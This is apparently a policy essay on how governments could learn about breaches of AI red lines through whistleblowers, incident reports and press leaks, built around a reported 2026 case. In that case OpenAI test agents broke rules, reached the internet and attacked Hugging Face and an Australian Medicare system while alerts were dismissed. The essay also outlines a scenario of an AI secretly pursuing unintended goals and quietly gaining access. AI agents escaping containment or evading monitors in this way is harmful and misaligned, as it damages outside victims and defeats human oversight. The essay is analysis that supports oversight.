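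At OpenAI, however, people saw parts of the problem well before the July attack. Around 26 May a team saw agents breaking the rules by reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test that triggered it continue. On 5 July responders found a serious compromise of an internal system and took the system offline, but cyber tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages that agents were exchanging. Many of these people seem to have treated what they saw as a technical fault rather than a breach of a safety limit. If so, better protection from retaliation would not have led them to report it.

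Months before the attack, two other employees e-mailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company added no safeguards. The warning might have helped to prevent the attack, but it became public more than ten weeks afterwards, on 29 September, when The New York Times revealed the exchange in an article that DT Next also published as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

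No employee is known to have been the first to reveal any incident in the table, though some may have reported privately to California's Attorney General. In 2024, by contrast, current and former employees revealed OpenAI's hurried testing and Microsoft's unapproved trial in India. Employees seem better placed to expose managers' decisions than things an AI agent did while nobody was watching.

SB 53 also did not cover the July attack, so the state depended on others for news of it. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. A broader definition of a critical safety incident would help, particularly because incident reports must already state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model (Goodwin, 2025).

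### Fewer witnesses as AI does more of the research

Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that AI is quickly taking over research work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude had led.

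Witnesses have not disappeared as fast as Claude has taken over the work. Engineers can still read code that Claude writes, and people supervised the work that Claude led. But a supervisor sees less than someone who does the work. An engineer who writes a training program line by line will probably notice an instruction that weakens a safeguard, while one who has to approve hundreds of changes a day could easily miss it.

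If automation cut the number of people who could see a breach from 20 to 4, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report that year would fall from about 18% to about 4%.

In the Hugging Face attack, agents already far outnumbered people. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Only a small number of employees used the main model behind it, and no one could have followed all the agents' actions as they happened.

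Automation also creates records that may partly replace witnesses. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. But the company holds the records and decides who may see them. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warning signs of May and June, which are the best evidence of whether employees could have recognised the danger earlier. An employee who knew about those signs could still tell the Attorney General, but one who never saw the agents' activity would also need access to the records.

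Stix and colleagues, including Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, describe a more serious possibility, in which a company might unknowingly give its research to an AI system that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system could gain access to more computers and data through its work without the people nominally in charge noticing anything unusual. They recommend that companies test for such behaviour before using a system internally, and tell selected staff and government agencies what the system can do. Officials would then know the system existed without waiting for an employee to report it. A government could offer companies energy or better security in return.

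### Breaches that nobody has measured

A person can work with a dangerous model every day without knowing it is dangerous, because its ability to help someone make a biological weapon becomes clear only when a competent tester checks for it. If the company never runs the test, nobody has a result to leak, and managers can truthfully say they know of no danger. China's system is equally affected, since a company cannot report an event it has not noticed.

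OpenAI discovered several of its incidents only when it reviewed past activity in light of the July attack. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company was reviewing agents' tests going back to November 2025. More incidents may therefore emerge that were recorded but that no employee noticed at the time.

Some red lines are hard to measure even with complete records. The IDAIS scientists want to rule out systems that improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research does not cross that line, because people supervised the work. If the share rose to 90% and the supervisors approved nearly everything, an employee might feel that human approval had become a formality. But her manager could point to the signature on every change, and she would have no agreed standard to show that the company had crossed the line.

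The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives avoided part of this problem because they only had to show that the company was not monitoring its models closely enough to find out whether they were dangerous. A law that requires monitoring can make such a complaint much stronger. According to Engadget, OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security. Under that rule, an employee could report missing monitoring as a violation before anyone knew what it would have found. China could add a similar requirement to its rules, but it would still depend on the developer or an inspector to reveal that monitoring was missing.

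### What a foreign government learns

A government that accepts a red line will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to it. Neither system provides this information, because reports go to domestic authorities that may keep them confidential. Officials in Washington and Beijing have no right to see reports made in the other country, whether by an engineer in San Francisco or by a company in Hangzhou to the provincial cyberspace office.

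Publishing every report would not entirely solve the problem, because a red line that holds produces no report. A rival has to draw conclusions from silence, which means more where news of a breach is likely to escape. Suppose American officials begin by thinking it equally likely that a Chinese developer has or has not crossed a line. Let *r* be the chance that news of a crossing would reach them within a year, and assume that they receive no false reports. After a silent year, the probability that the developer has crossed the line is

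(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

The probability falls from 50% to about 41% if *r* is 30%, but only to about 49% if *r* is 3%. If the chance of news stays the same every year, officials would need about six years of silence to bring the probability down to 10% when *r* is 30%, and about 72 years when it is 3%. These values are invented, but they show why a rival could reasonably distrust silence from a country where few people can speak.

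Even a friendly government can learn of a breach late. OpenAI sent its message about Medicare to an Australian inbox for public tip-offs, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the message until nine days after OpenAI sent it, according to Information Age. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A government may want to keep a breach quiet while it repairs the damage, even when the company at fault is foreign.

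Escaped agents are the main exception to this lack of visibility, because their victims may be in other countries. OpenAI's agents left traces on websites in several countries, which outsiders could study without permission from OpenAI or the US government. A Chinese developer's escaped agents might leave similar traces in the West. But Kitts and colleagues had unusually helpful clues, and agents that did not use their developer's name would be harder to identify. A developer that skips tests or conceals capabilities leaves no such traces abroad.

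### Press leaks and their asymmetry

Western newspapers partly fill the gap. The Straits Times republished the Times article about OpenAI's ignored warnings as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) at 7.05 a.m. Singapore time on 30 September. At 9.33 a.m. in Beijing, which is in the same time zone, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published its own summary, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Chinese officials could therefore learn that American executives had dismissed a safety warning without relying on espionage or a treaty.

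Rivals can also read what other open institutions release. In November, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the Medicare breach after a senator asked for them. The Chinese government can read these documents too, which gives it evidence about American developers that it could not get from SB 53's confidential reports.

But leaks are an unreliable way to check a red line. Newspapers are more likely to report a safeguard that failed than one that worked, so foreign readers get a poor sense of how often companies keep their promises. The news may arrive too late to matter, and rival officials might suspect that someone planted it to mislead them. The Chinese summary also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, but a reader in Beijing had no way to confirm this.

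Much less information gets out of China, because employees there risk prosecution and the Party supervises the newspapers that might otherwise publish their warnings. The anonymous account from Huawei did get out, but it was about copied models rather than a danger the state wanted to hide.

American intelligence agencies may learn more, but publishing their findings could expose their sources, so those findings would do less to reassure the public or other governments. China can probably learn more from the press about American breaches than the United States can about Chinese ones.

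This asymmetry could make an agreement harder to keep. Chinese officials would read about American failures and might decide that the United States was not complying, while American officials would hear little from China and might assume that developers there were hiding something. A Chinese company that respected every limit would have trouble convincing outsiders, who could not easily tell whether the lack of reports meant compliance or a successful cover-up.

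Beri and Baker suggest an international whistleblower programme, which could discourage countries from cheating by raising the risk of discovery. They also suggest American visas for AI whistleblowers from abroad. A visa could help an engineer who had already reached safety, but not one trying to get a message out of China without being caught. Even if her message got out, it could reveal a breach she had seen but could not prove that other projects were keeping to the red line.
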